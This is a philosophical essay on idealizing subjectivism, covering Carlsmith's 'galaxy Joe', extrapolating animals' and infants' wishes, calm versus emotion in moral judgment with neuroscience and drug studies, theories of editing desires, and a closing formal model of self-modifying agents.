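Idealizing subjectivism has been roughly the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's best guess about the nature of value, though he doubts that it can supply an authoritative standard. He thinks that people who write about full information treat it too casually, as if an ordinary human could have it after a few modest changes. He thinks a being with full information, if the idea makes sense at all, would be more like a god than like a well-traveled version of himself. As an example, he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy.

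### Galaxy Joe and the puppies

In Carlsmith's story, galaxy Joe shows the ordinary Joe his ideal world. Complex patterns of light bounce between tiny, mirror-like machines that somehow seem to flow. The machines are computing something humans have no concept for, so Carlsmith gives it a number instead of a name. Galaxy Joe says he can't explain its appeal, but that it is a bit like happiness, and he mentions abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe replies that the closest short answer is no.

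Joe can create either this world or one full of happy puppies. He can see what is good about the puppies and leans towards them. Galaxy Joe tells him this would be an extremely serious mistake. Carlsmith stipulates that Joe would agree if he went through the same enhancement, and asks whether galaxy Joe is therefore right about what is valuable for Joe, or has become a kind of alien who merely began as Joe.

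People often take advice they don't understand. A patient may have no idea how a drug works, but she already wants to get well, and she can find out whether other patients recovered. Galaxy Joe is recommending an end, not a means to something Joe already wants, so Joe can't check the advice against results. Under idealizing subjectivism, there is also no fact about value, independent of idealized wants, that could show galaxy Joe has chosen the right end. If galaxy Joe could explain what the mirrors have in common with the things Joe loves, Joe could decide whether he cares about it.

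Galaxy Joe's failure to explain what he values doesn't count against him either. He would be equally unable to explain it whether he had discovered something precious that human concepts can't express or his values had drifted along the way. Joe would hear the same speech in both cases, so he can't tell from it which one he is in.

The example is slightly loaded, because the puppies are conscious and the mirrors apparently are not. Many people think that a world in which nobody feels anything can't be good for anyone, and they would find it easier to trust galaxy Joe if he had answered yes. But then they are judging him by whether his advice fits what they already value, and if that is the test, they have little need for his greater intelligence.

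Yudkowsky can imagine turning the world over to incomprehensible wishes, but writes that he "would want there to be a comprehensible reason", since otherwise he finds it hard to remember why he cares. Perhaps galaxy Joe could offer such a reason by explaining his history instead of his mirrors. He might present a long series of Joes, each a little cleverer than the one before and able to explain his values to him. The ordinary Joe could question the nearest of them and take the rest on trust. That would be much better than a bare assurance, but it would not rule out drift, because many small changes, each acceptable to the Joe just before it, can add up to something the first Joe would have refused.

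### Dogs, ants and infants

Carlsmith also considers enhancing a much simpler mind. Suppose a family has to decide whether to put down an old dog called Fido. It would be strange to ask what Fido would want if he had the brain of a galaxy. The family and the vet look instead at how much pain he is in, whether he eats, and whether he still gets up to greet people. They do correct some of his mistakes. If he finds a bar of chocolate, they take it away because it is poisonous to dogs, much as a friend would take away the petrol. They can do this without imagining what Fido would want if he understood toxicology.

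An ant is a harder case, since it has only about 250,000 neurons to a human's 86 billion or so. To turn an ant into a reasoner with full information, a theorist would have to add language, long-term planning and nearly everything else that makes up a mind. Another theorist could add different things and get a reasoner with different wants, and almost nothing about the ant would justify choosing one over the other. Carlsmith extends the idea to rocks and eggs, where a question like "If I were an egg, would I be rotten?" has no sensible answer.

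crazy88 and Muehlhauser distinguish an idealized agent from an extrapolated one in a way that helps here. They call an agent idealized if it simply has certain features, such as unlimited speed of thought, and extrapolated if it results from changing the original by a particular process. A theorist can always describe a brilliant being and call it the ideal ant. It is much less clear that any process leads from an actual ant to that being and not to a thousand others.

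Human infants are a harder case, because they also start far below the target but hardly anyone thinks their good consists only of milk and warmth. Yudkowsky discusses them while arguing against an AI that would act on each individual's extrapolated wishes separately. He points out that a six-month-old has no aim of becoming an adult, and that this expectation comes from the infant's genes and parents. An AI that extrapolated only from the infant's present mind might produce what he calls a super-infant, with great abilities but perhaps without the moral and social complexity even to want rescuing.

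Yudkowsky thinks allowing this would be "following philosophy off a cliff", though he concedes that a later civilization might see nothing wrong with it. As one alternative, he mentions requiring immature minds to grow up first, so a six-year-old would have to become an eighteen-year-old before deciding what to become next.

That rule is sensible, but an idealizing subjectivist will find it awkward to defend. The infant's own wants give no reason to choose ordinary growth over becoming a super-infant. If the theorist chooses ordinary growth because an adult life is better for the child, the theorist is relying on a standard independent of the child's idealized wants. If the theorist chooses it because it is normal, the answer depends on what happens to be normal, and a normal childhood in ancient Sparta prepared boys for war. Yudkowsky raises the same question about people with Alzheimer's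 disease, but their case is easier in one respect, since they once had adult wishes that a theorist could consult.

### Extrapolating squirrels

Moret (2023), in *Taking into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, proposes that a superintelligent AI should act on the extrapolated wishes of all sentient beings, including wild animals, farm animals and any digital minds that can feel. The AI would make detailed models of their minds, give the models more knowledge and better reasoning, and follow the resulting wishes, without having to alter the animals themselves.

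Moret compares leaving animals out of the extrapolation to extrapolating only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built the AI. Those left out would depend on the goodwill of those included, and he thinks humanity's record with farm animals gives little reason to rely on human goodwill. He also denies that animals are too simple to include. Squirrels can't reflect on their values, but humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either, and in both cases the enhancement would supply the missing ability.

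According to Arbital, a reason to leave animals out is that their extrapolated preferences might be very strange. Animals might, for example, want to become god-emperors and rule over other animals that suffer. Moret grants that an extrapolated squirrel might have weird preferences and that nobody now knows what they would be. In an online comment, he suggests that ants' extrapolated wishes might include raising actual ants to a superhuman level, just as humans' wishes might include doing this for humans. But he thinks the victims' wishes would also count and would outweigh cruel preferences, because the desire to be free from unbearable suffering is probably the strongest desire any sentient being can have.

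This reply depends on the aversion to agony surviving an enhancement whose other effects are unknown. That aversion seems more likely to survive than almost any other desire, since it doesn't seem to rest on a belief that further thought could overturn. But if this is all that anyone can predict about an enhanced squirrel, people can learn as much from an ordinary squirrel caught in a trap. Moret makes a good case that squirrels' interests should count directly, but he gives much less reason to think that an enhanced squirrel would be the right judge of those interests. He can accept this criticism, because he offers his proposal as a goal for an AI and not as a theory of what makes things good.

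His comparison between squirrels and humans is harder to dismiss. If enhancement creates the ability to reflect on a squirrel's values, and the result seems to have little to do with the squirrel, then the same may be true of a human who becomes galaxy Joe. Arbital argues for including very young children because ignoring powerless people would be unfair, the children will live in the future the AI shapes, and their relatives might take offense. These are good reasons for giving children a say, but they don't show that an enhanced infant represents the original infant any better than an enhanced squirrel represents the original squirrel.

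### What sets adults apart

The most promising difference is that adults already have views about how they should think. They wish they were less forgetful, they distrust decisions they made in a hurry, and they ask themselves what they would think if they understood a problem better. An ant has no such views. So a theorist who gives an adult a better memory is often making a change the adult would welcome, and doesn't have to invent a direction for it. Adults can also object to a proposed change after hearing it explained.

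But these views cover only a small part of the enhancement needed to become galaxy Joe. A woman who wishes she could remember names has expressed no opinion about acquiring concepts that no human can grasp. Differences in size suggest how far the enhancement would go beyond anything she had in mind. A human has roughly 340,000 times as many neurons as an ant, and the stars of the Milky Way have about 10<sup>41</sup> times the mass of a human brain. Neurons and mass are different measures, and neither measures intelligence, but on any such comparison an adult human is far closer to the ant than to galaxy Joe. If the ant's distance from galaxy Joe is a reason to doubt that its enhanced version would speak for it, adults have the same reason to doubt that their enhanced versions would speak for them.

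So the difference between adults and ants supports moderate enhancement quite well, and supports it less the further the enhancement goes.

### The case for large gains

People do defer to later selves who will have concepts they don't yet have. A seventeen-year-old music student may find Beethoven's late quartets shapeless, then study harmony for ten years and come to love them. She doesn't think her training replaced her taste. Even at seventeen she would probably have trusted her older self's opinion over her own, and this may be part of why she enrolled. If ten years of study can give her later opinions more authority, it isn't obvious why a hundred years, or a larger memory, should give them less.

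Yudkowsky makes a similar point about history by imagining Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. If people in 1800 could have vetoed any future that shocked them, they would have blocked changes that their descendants consider clear improvements. A person's shock at what a wiser version of them wants is therefore weak evidence that the wiser version has gone wrong. The descendants are judging by the standards of 2000, but few people who object on that ground would give the people of 1800 a veto.

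Anyone who wants to cap the reasoner's intelligence must also say where the cap belongs and why. Constraints such as energy use and the size of the birth canal limited how large human brains could become, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were just large enough for people to understand their own good. Other caps seem no easier to justify. Carlsmith considers defining his values as whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, then wonders why he shouldn't use a hundred copies or a billion years.

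Some proposed caps depend on the person instead of on a number. Norlin's cap is whatever the person is capable of knowing. A commenter on the Arbital article proposes limiting the reasoner to the knowledge and skills that the person could gain with enough time and resources. The commenter hopes that such a reasoner would see the original as misinformed rather than disabled, and so would not conclude, as Sobel feared it might, that the original is better off dead. Both caps keep the reasoner closer to the original than galaxy Joe is, but they are less firm than they look, because a person with enough resources might buy a device that doubled their memory and then use it to design a better one. A theorist would have to exclude such devices explicitly and explain why a notebook is allowed.

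The argument from deference is strong, but the music student has two advantages over Joe. She can meet people who have taken the course and can explain at least part of what they hear in the quartets, and she can leave after one term if she dislikes what is happening to her. These advantages justify trust in a mind well beyond her present one, but Joe has neither when he listens to galaxy Joe. It is also unfair to ask only the defender of a cap for a justification, since Loeb's dilemma means that whoever enlarges the reasoner must explain why its wants still count as the person's own. A cap can be somewhat arbitrary and still be better than none. Legislators can't prove that adulthood should begin at eighteen and not at nineteen, but a minimum age is still better than letting young children sign contracts.

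## Altering emotions: calm, empathy and the removal of hatred

A person can know every relevant fact, follow every argument and still decide badly because they are furious. Suppose a woman quarrels with her brother at their mother's funeral. That evening she understands the will perfectly and wants him to get nothing. A month later, having learned nothing new, she wants him to have half. More knowledge or intelligence seems unlikely to have helped her that evening, which is why many theorists also specify what the idealized reasoner should feel.

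### Firth's ideal observer and the cool hour

The American philosopher Roderick Firth, in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1951), argued that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. A reference entry hosted by EPFL, a Swiss university, lists the six traits he required:

- omniscience about nonmoral facts
- omnipercipience, the ability to picture all those facts vividly
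- disinterestedness, or having no personal stake
- dispassionateness
- consistency
- normality in every other respect

Firth limited the observer's knowledge to nonmoral facts because the theory would be circular if the observer already knew which acts were right. The observer's reactions determine what is right, not what is good for one person, and the observer isn't an improved version of anyone in particular. But idealizing subjectivists often borrow the requirement that the observer be dispassionate.

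Firth used "dispassionate" to mean that the observer lacks emotions directed at particular individuals, such as jealousy and personal hatred, not that it feels nothing. His list is therefore more coherent than it first appears. He can allow that an otherwise normal being who vividly pictures a child's burns will be distressed, but he rules out being more distressed because the child is one's own. In *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, Rankin (2010) argues that even this kind of theory needs more feeling, and that the ideal judge must be passionate because passion gives a motive to act and keeps the standard within human reach.

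An older and milder requirement comes from Joseph Butler, an English clergyman whose sermons of 1726 describe people sitting down "in a cool hour" to ask whether they can justify their pursuits to themselves. Butler asks people only to wait until their hatred subsides, not to become incapable of it. Carlsmith gives a case where trusting calm reflection seems right. A boulder has trapped a man's hand, and he will die unless he cuts the hand off. He really doesn't want to, but if he could reflect dispassionately, he would want himself to do it.

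### Two views of emotion

On what might be called the distortion view, emotions interfere with a judgment that the person could make without them. On the constitutive view, emotions are part of valuing itself. Someone who values a friend is disposed to enjoy his company, worry when he is ill and grieve when he dies. If all these dispositions disappeared, it would be odd to say that the friend still mattered to them as before. Williams leans toward the constitutive view when he includes patterns of emotional reaction in a person's motivational set.

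On the distortion view, if the woman's anger only interferes with her judgment, a theorist may remove it by letting a month pass, giving her a sedative or deleting it outright. Any method is acceptable as long as it removes the interference and nothing else.

The constitutive view permits much less, because weakening an emotion weakens the value it belongs to. A theorist may still correct an emotion that rests on a mistake. If the woman is angry because she thinks her brother emptied their mother's bank account, and he didn't, learning the truth may end her anger. But if he did empty it, a sedative would make her care less about a real wrong.

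Neither view fits every emotion. Someone who hasn't slept may snap at whoever walks in first, and this irritation reveals little about what they value, whereas a parent's love for a child reveals a lot. The woman's anger is probably a mixture, since the missing money gives her a reason to be angry and a week of bad sleep makes her angrier. To remove only the anger that the bad sleep added, a theorist would have to know how angry she should be about the money.

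Calm can also hide something a person values. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a man is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows that the same money, given to a malaria charity, would be expected to save several lives. He is inclined to buy the piano, and he is calm partly because the children he could save are out of sight. If he saw what saving their lives would mean, he would want to give the money away.

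### Why a cool hour should outrank a hot one

Carlsmith asks why an idealized reasoner should be calm instead of impassioned. Idealizing subjectivists have no independent record of a person's true values, so they can't show that people identify those values more often when calm. They also can't call anger a bias until they say what it biases people away from.

Part of the answer is that anger keeps people from thinking about facts they know. On the evening of the funeral, the woman may not be thinking about the years her brother spent nursing their mother. Calm would then let her knowledge affect what she wants, and the case for informed desires would support it. This explains much of the appeal of a cool hour, but it doesn't apply when a person has all the facts in mind and still wants different things in different moods.

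Another reason to favor the calm decision is that it is more stable. Fury usually lasts hours or days before the calmer attitude returns, but a will takes effect for good. If the woman decides when she is calm, she is more likely to stand by her decision for most of her life. This is good practical advice, but it gives too much weight to how long an attitude lasts. Some grudges last forty years. The piano buyer's lack of concern for distant children may be one of his most stable traits, and he may later think he should have acted on what he felt the one afternoon they moved him.

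The stronger reply is that people trust their calm judgments more. They apologize for what they said in anger more often than for what they said calmly. If the woman disowns her angry wishes whenever she looks back on them, a theorist who discounts them is applying her standard rather than the theorist's own. The rule could therefore differ between people. A poet who thinks she sees what matters only when she is moved would have reason to give more weight to the judgments she makes in that state.

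However, what people approve of also depends on their mood. The woman prefers being calm when she is calm, but at the funeral she might say that she is always too soft on her brother the next morning. Her approval carries most weight if she gives it in both states. A man may approve of calm even while angry, for example, when he warns his friends not to let him send any emails that night.

### Moral judgment after damage to the prefrontal cortex

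Some experiments come fairly close to changing a person's emotions while leaving their knowledge and intelligence alone. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) studied six adults with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain needed for normal social emotions. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143. A clinician rated the loss of empathy, embarrassment and guilt as severe in five of them and somewhat milder in the sixth. The comparison groups were twelve people with brain damage elsewhere and twelve healthy people.

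Each participant answered yes or no to 50 imaginary proposals. Eighteen had nothing to do with morality. Eleven were moral but "impersonal", such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The other 21 were "personal", such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. The three groups of participants did not differ significantly in their answers to the nonmoral and impersonal proposals.

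Eight of the personal proposals were easy, such as abandoning a baby to avoid caring for it, and all six patients rejected every one. The other 13 were hard, such as smothering one's baby to save several people. On these, the odds that a patient would say yes were 4.7 times those of a healthy participant and 5.4 times those of a participant with other brain damage. The patients said yes more often on each of the 13. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the rules against harming people and in favor of saving more of them, but lacked the emotional reaction that usually helps settle a conflict between the two.

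This result fits both views of emotion. Defenders of the distortion view can say that the patients see clearly that several lives outweigh one, while defenders of the constitutive view can say that the patients have lost part of what makes killing matter to people.

Other findings suggest that the patients weren't simply calmer than everyone else. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Patients with this damage rejected unfair offers unusually often, which Koenigs and colleagues attribute to poorly controlled frustration. So the damage dulled compassion and guilt but made the patients easier to anger. *The role of social cognition in decision making* (2008) concludes that altered emotional responsiveness alone can't easily explain both results, and notes that the game involved real money while the dilemmas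 were imaginary.

The patients also tend to judge actions by their outcomes and neglect intentions, according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (2018). They may see little wrong with a man who tries to poison a colleague and fails. Few people would want their idealized reasoner to judge actions this way.

The main finding has held up well, though it came from only six patients. Critics objected that some of the dilemmas were badly constructed, but Koenigs and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalyzed only the suitable ones, as *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* (2010) reports. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* (2014) lists later studies in which patients with frontal injuries or frontotemporal dementia shifted the same way.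 In one study covered by the review *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (2026), 13 patients with this dementia gave more utilitarian answers than 19 healthy people, even to easy personal dilemmas. Damage elsewhere can have the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (2016), McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, approved of sacrificing one person less often than healthy people did and were more emotionally aroused during the task.

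It is less clear how someone who says yes reached that answer. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) criticizes researchers who treat a yes as the product of reasoning and a no as the product of emotion. This labeling works only if people use no other kind of thinking, reasoning always leads to a yes and emotion to a no, and neither produces mistakes. A participant could also say yes without calculating anything, because the killing doesn't bother them much, and a theorist who saw only the answers could mistake that indifference for clear thinking. *Cold or calculating* (Wiech, Kahane and colleagues, 2013) links some utilitarian judgments to a weaker aversion to harming people.

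### Moral judgment on a serotonin drug

Drugs allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can test the same healthy person with and without the change. *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (Crockett et al., 2010) compared citalopram, an antidepressant that prolongs the action of the brain chemical serotonin, with a placebo and with atomoxetine, which acts on a different brain chemical. According to NEJM Clinician, the study had 24 healthy volunteers. Each took all three treatments at different times, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which one they were taking.

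On citalopram, the volunteers became more likely to forbid harming one person to save several, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Prefrontal damage has the opposite effects. Siegel and Crockett (2013), in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, add that the effect on moral judgment came almost entirely from volunteers who scored high on a test of empathy.

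These were still judgments about imaginary deaths. In a later experiment with real pain, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, gave 89 volunteers either citalopram or a placebo. Each made 172 choices between amounts of money for themselves and numbers of mildly painful electric shocks, either for themselves or for a stranger. A computer then picked one choice and carried it out. Leaving aside a correction for people's greater sensitivity to losses, the researchers modeled the value of switching from one option to another as

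*V* = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

κ (kappa) measures how heavily a person weighs harm against profit. Someone with a κ of 0 will accept any number of shocks for a little more money. As κ approaches 1, a person will give up more and more money to prevent a single shock. A person is indifferent to one more shock when it pays κ/(1 − κ).

Citalopram raised κ. The average price of a shock to the stranger rose from 44p to 73p, and that of a shock to oneself from 35p to 60p. The drug did not change how much the shocks hurt, and its small effects on mood didn't explain the increase. Another 86 volunteers took either a placebo or levodopa, which raises dopamine levels. On placebo, people demanded more money to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves, but on levodopa this difference largely disappeared.

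Not every drug has such effects. Lorazepam, which reduces anxiety, is perhaps the drug that comes closest to producing the calm of a cool hour. *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm* (2024) describes two experiments, with 41 and 31 participants, in which the drug affected what people chose to do but not what they judged permissible. *Acute lorazepam administration does not significantly affect moral attitudes or judgments* (2025) likewise reports no significant change in blame, praise or attitudes to justice. The biology of citalopram is also uncertain, since a single dose can lower serotonin in some parts of the brain, as *Serotonin depletion amplifies distinct human social emotions* (2021) notes. This makes the citalopram results harder to explain, but it doesn't cast doubt on the finding that people's choices changed.

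### Whether there is a neutral setting

The distortion view would be easiest to apply if emotions had a neutral setting at which they no longer affected judgment. The shock experiment suggests why such a setting is hard to find. Setting κ to 0 produces someone who doesn't care about pain, not an impartial judge of pain and profit. The volunteers on placebo were not at zero, and nothing in the data shows that 44p is more accurate than 73p.

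Moral judgments also differ among healthy people who haven't taken any drug. Freitas and Osório (2022), in *Moral judgment and hormones*, reviewed 20 studies and found that people with more of the stress hormone cortisol tended to make fewer utilitarian choices, but only in highly emotional dilemmas. Negative emotions can also affect judgments in different directions. Siegel and Crockett describe an experiment in which disgust made people less willing to endorse harmful actions and anger made them more willing. In another, negative emotions made people more likely to answer "no" both when asked whether harming one person was permissible and when asked whether *not* harming that person was permissible. A theorist therefore can't correct for strong feeling by shifting everyone's answers by the same amount in the same direction.

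The experiments show that changes in emotional processing can change moral judgments, but they can't establish which emotional setting a reasoner should have. A believer in objective moral truth could accept all the results and still think that one group judges better. The experiments also don't show that every value depends on the setting, since patients with prefrontal damage refused to abandon the baby as firmly as everyone else. A theorist could give more weight to wants that stay the same across a wide range of moods, but would still have to decide how wide, since patients with frontotemporal dementia sometimes differ even on the easy cases.

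### Empathy and hatred

Theorists often want the idealized reasoner to have more empathy. Empathy can mean understanding what other people feel, which is a kind of knowledge that full information already requires. It can also mean being moved by what they feel, which changes what the reasoner wants. A skilled torturer may understand pain very well without being moved by it. So a theorist who adds concern for others needs a reason beyond making the reasoner better informed, such as the original reasoner's wish to be kinder.

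Removing hatred raises the same difficulty, as in Yudkowsky's case of Fred, who hates Steve. Removal is easiest to justify when the person would be glad to lose the hatred or when it depends on a false belief. A father who has hated his daughter's killer for twenty years is a harder case. He is right about what happened, still approves of the hatred on calm days, and thinks that giving it up would be disloyal to his daughter. Stability and his own approval are the best reasons for preferring his calm states to his heated ones, and here both favor keeping the hatred. Firth's observer could not share it, but an idealizing subjectivist who wants to remove it can't just call hatred bad. They would have to show that something else the father cares about counts against it.

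## Editing desires: removing, adding and reordering what one wants

A father who hates his daughter's killer wants him to suffer, and no new fact seems likely to change that. A drug or an operation might still remove the desire directly, and a theorist can remove it by stipulating that the idealized reasoner lacks it. Theorists often remove cravings and spite this way, and some also add desires or change which of two desires is stronger. Such edits need more justification than adding knowledge does, because the purpose of idealizing is to find out what the person wants.

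### Learned changes and direct changes

Desires often change as a side effect of learning. If a friend convinced the gin drinker that his bottle held gin after all, he would want to drink from it again, because the desire comes and goes with the belief. A direct edit changes a desire without changing a belief. If a surgeon removed a smoker's craving, the smoker would have learned nothing about cigarettes, and finding out that they were harmless would not bring the craving back. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy was an attempt to change desires with facts and logic alone.

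People already edit their own desires in small ways. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, points out that a person can get rid of a desire either by satisfying it or by eliminating it with something like tranquilizers or cold showers. Most hungry people would rather have dinner than a pill that ends their hunger, which suggests they want more than relief. Watson thinks many would feel they had lost something if tasteless capsules replaced meals for good. So an appetite can be worth keeping even if it didn't come from a judgment about what is good, and a theorist who deletes someone's "mere appetites" may delete part of what that person values.

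An editor can also keep all the desires and change only their order. Suppose a woman wants to write a novel and wants to watch television every evening. Her editor could remove the desire to watch television, add a love of getting up early, or make the desire to write the stronger of the two.

### Frankfurt's unwilling addict

Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971, reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982) compares two men who have the same addiction and always give in to it in the end. One of them, the unwilling addict, hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this last desire a second-order volition.

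The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same two conflicting desires and plan cleverly to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire wins. Frankfurt holds that the unwilling addict, by forming his volition, identifies with the desire to refrain and withdraws from the craving. This is why the unwilling addict can say he takes the drug against his will, even though the craving is his own.

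Some second-order desires are not volitions. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to crave the drug himself, to understand his patients better. The doctor has no wish to take the drug, and before the craving began he might make sure that he couldn't get any.

Frankfurt used the unwilling addict to explain free will, not idealization, but the case suggests a rule that allows any edit the person's second-order volitions support. This rule allows less than it first seems to. The addict wants his desire to abstain to override his craving, which could happen while he still feels the craving. His volition therefore supports reordering his desires, but only a further wish never to feel the craving would support removing it. The rule also gives no guidance about wantons, who have no second-order volitions and who, according to Frankfurt, include all very young children and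 all non-human animals.

### Why a second-order desire should win

Watson's *Free Agency* asks why the unwilling addict's second-order volition should count for more than his craving. The volition is itself a desire, so adding it to the conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". A person could also be a wanton about his second-order volitions, meaning that he doesn't care which of them wins. Adding a third-order desire would only raise the same question again.

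Frankfurt anticipated this objection. He replied that a person can identify with a desire "decisively", and that such a commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson finds this arbitrary, because refusing to go further up the series is not a reason for stopping there. He adds that if commitment is what matters, people can commit themselves directly to a course of action, which makes the higher orders unnecessary.

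Frankfurt also concedes that people may form second-order volitions capriciously and irresponsibly. These volitions can also come from a bad source. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from birth, might have effective second-order volitions. People whose government made them love their work and want to go on loving it would pass Frankfurt's test.

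Watson's own proposal separates valuing something from desiring it. He describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The player sees nothing good in the injury, not even a good that other considerations outweigh, but he still wants to inflict it. For Watson, people's values are the principles and ends that they would say, in a cool and honest moment, define a good life. The unwilling addict's wish outranks his craving because he judges that a life without the drug is better, and this is a judgment about how to live, not about his desires.

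This seems the better account because it explains why the doctor's wish to feel a craving has no special authority over his other desires. It also distinguishes two reasons why the man who enjoys his colleague's failures might wish he didn't. He may think that spite makes a life worse, or he may only be embarrassed that someone noticed. The wish is second-order in both cases, but it expresses one of his values only in the first.

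However, Watson's test relies on what a person values in a cool moment, so a theorist who uses it must still justify preferring calm judgments. People's stated values can also rest on errors. Watson describes a man who believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees nothing to be said for them. By both Frankfurt's test and Watson's, an editor may remove these desires. But if there is no devil, telling him so might instead remove his wish to be rid of them.

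Upbringing causes a further difficulty. Watson describes someone who sees no reason to stay married but still recoils from divorce, having learned as a child that it is wicked. This aversion sounds like a moral judgment, but Watson says it is only a habit. To use his distinction, a theorist must be able to tell from outside whether such an aversion is a judgment or a habit.

### Smith on coherence

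In *Internal Reasons* (1995), the philosopher Michael Smith accepted most of Williams's account of deliberation but added the task of making one's desires as a whole more coherent and unified. In passages quoted in Lee Overton's 1996 review of the paper, Smith argues that a person with many specific desires can ask whether adding a more general one would justify them. If it would, the enlarged set is rationally preferable to the old one. Smith concludes that "systematic reasoning creates new underived desires and destroys old".

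For example, a woman visits an elderly neighbor, gives blood and lends her tools to anyone who asks, but has never seen a connection between these habits. Reflection might lead her to a general desire to help people, which would extend to strangers she had never thought about. She also enjoys humiliating waiters. That desire fits with nothing else she cares about, so Smith would expect her to drop it. His proposal is attractive because these edits start from desires she already has.

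Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, denies that rationality requires us to systematize our desires. He imagines liking greyhounds for their strength, poodles for their elegance and Chihuahuas because they fit in a purse. He could come to love dogs in general, but he could also dislike the first Scottish terrier he met without being any less rational. Hills compares the generalization to the old European belief that all swans are white. That belief was right or wrong depending on a fact about swans, but an idealizing subjectivist has no such fact to appeal to in the case of dogs.

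Hills also argues that conflicting desires differ from contradictory beliefs, at least one of which must be false. If a man with five dollars wants to give five to each of two charities, he can't do both, but neither desire is a mistake, and it would hardly improve him to stop caring about one of the charities. Overton makes a related complaint, that nothing in Smith's argument prevents a person from leaving some arbitrary desires unchanged.

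Smith has since given up part of the argument. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he hoped that ideal reasoners who made their desires coherent would all come to want the same things. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) calls his attempt to defend this a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, "Shinger" and "Shcanlon", who each study the other's arguments and bring their own beliefs and desires into balance. One ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist, and each has reasons for rejecting the other's starting points. Smith sees no way to say which of them is the ideal reasoner without assuming what is desirable.

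Treating unity as a goal is also dangerous. A person who wants only one thing has perfectly unified desires, so the quickest way to make someone coherent is to delete all their desires but one. Smith can reply that desires the person already has must justify each change. But then those desires mostly determine which changes are allowed, and coherence can only settle what they leave open.

Smith's newer view adds two desires to every ideal agent, whatever that agent started with. The first is that all agents keep their abilities to learn and to satisfy their desires. The second is not to interfere when others, or the agent's own later selves, use these abilities. He argues that ideal agents reliably do what they have most reason to do, and that they can be reliable only if they have both desires. Smith treats "agent" as a kind like "parasite", whose members can be ranked by how well they do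 what defines the kind. Someone might accept the ranking but not care about being a good agent. Smith's best reply is that being an agent, unlike being a parasite, is not optional. Even so, respect for a later self's desires doesn't settle which desires that self should have.

### The present-value rule

In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Noggle (1999) argues that a theorist can't just describe an ideal character and edit people toward it. If Noggle became more spiritual, he might want a life of meditation, and if he became more worldly, he might want to leave philosophy and get an MBA. To say which of these traits is ideal, a theorist must already know what makes a life good for him.

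The obvious alternative is to let the original reasoner's own values judge each edit. This gives the present-value rule, which permits an edit *m* only if

E[*U*<sub>now</sub> | *m*] ≥ E[*U*<sub>now</sub> | no edit]

*U*<sub>now</sub> is the score of a possible future under the reasoner's present values. E is the expected score, the average over possible futures weighted by their probability. The rule compares the expected scores with and without the edit, using the values the reasoner has *before* the edit for both.

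A rival rule uses the reasoner's new values to score the future that would follow an edit. It permits the edit if the reasoner would do at least as well by its new values with the edit as it would by its old values without it.

Suppose a woman is planning her next 1,000 evenings. She now values an evening with friends at 10 points, an evening at the piano at 6 and an evening counting pebbles at 0. Her friends are free on 40 percent of evenings, and she plays the piano on the rest. Someone offers to edit her desires so that she would value an evening counting pebbles at 10 points and any other evening at 0. She would be able to count pebbles every evening.

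| | Scored by present values | Scored by edited values |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1,000 × (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6) = 7,600 | 0 |
| Edit | 0 | 10,000 |

The present-value rule compares 0 with 7,600 and forbids the edit. The rival rule compares 10,000 with 7,600 and approves it. The second comparison is questionable because nothing shows that 10 points for counting pebbles equal 10 points for seeing friends. Using the edited values for both futures would avoid this problem, but the comparison would then be 10,000 with 0, which favors the edit even more. Almost any edit would pass this version of the test, since people who have a desire are usually better at satisfying it than people who lack it.

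The present-value rule permits some changes to desires. Suppose a drug would end the woman's love of the piano but make her outgoing enough to see friends on 80 percent of evenings. On the others she would watch television, which is worth 0 by her present values. The total would be 8,000, so the rule permits the drug. The rule depends on how well the future goes by her present values, and losing one of her desires may serve those values better. In a well-known thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because the results would be terrible by his present values.

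### The formal result

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies both ways of scoring the future in a mathematical model of artificial agents. At each step the agent acts on its environment and may also replace its policy, which selects its actions, or its utility function, which scores the results. Each step earns a score between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies that score by a factor γ (gamma) below 1, so the largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9.

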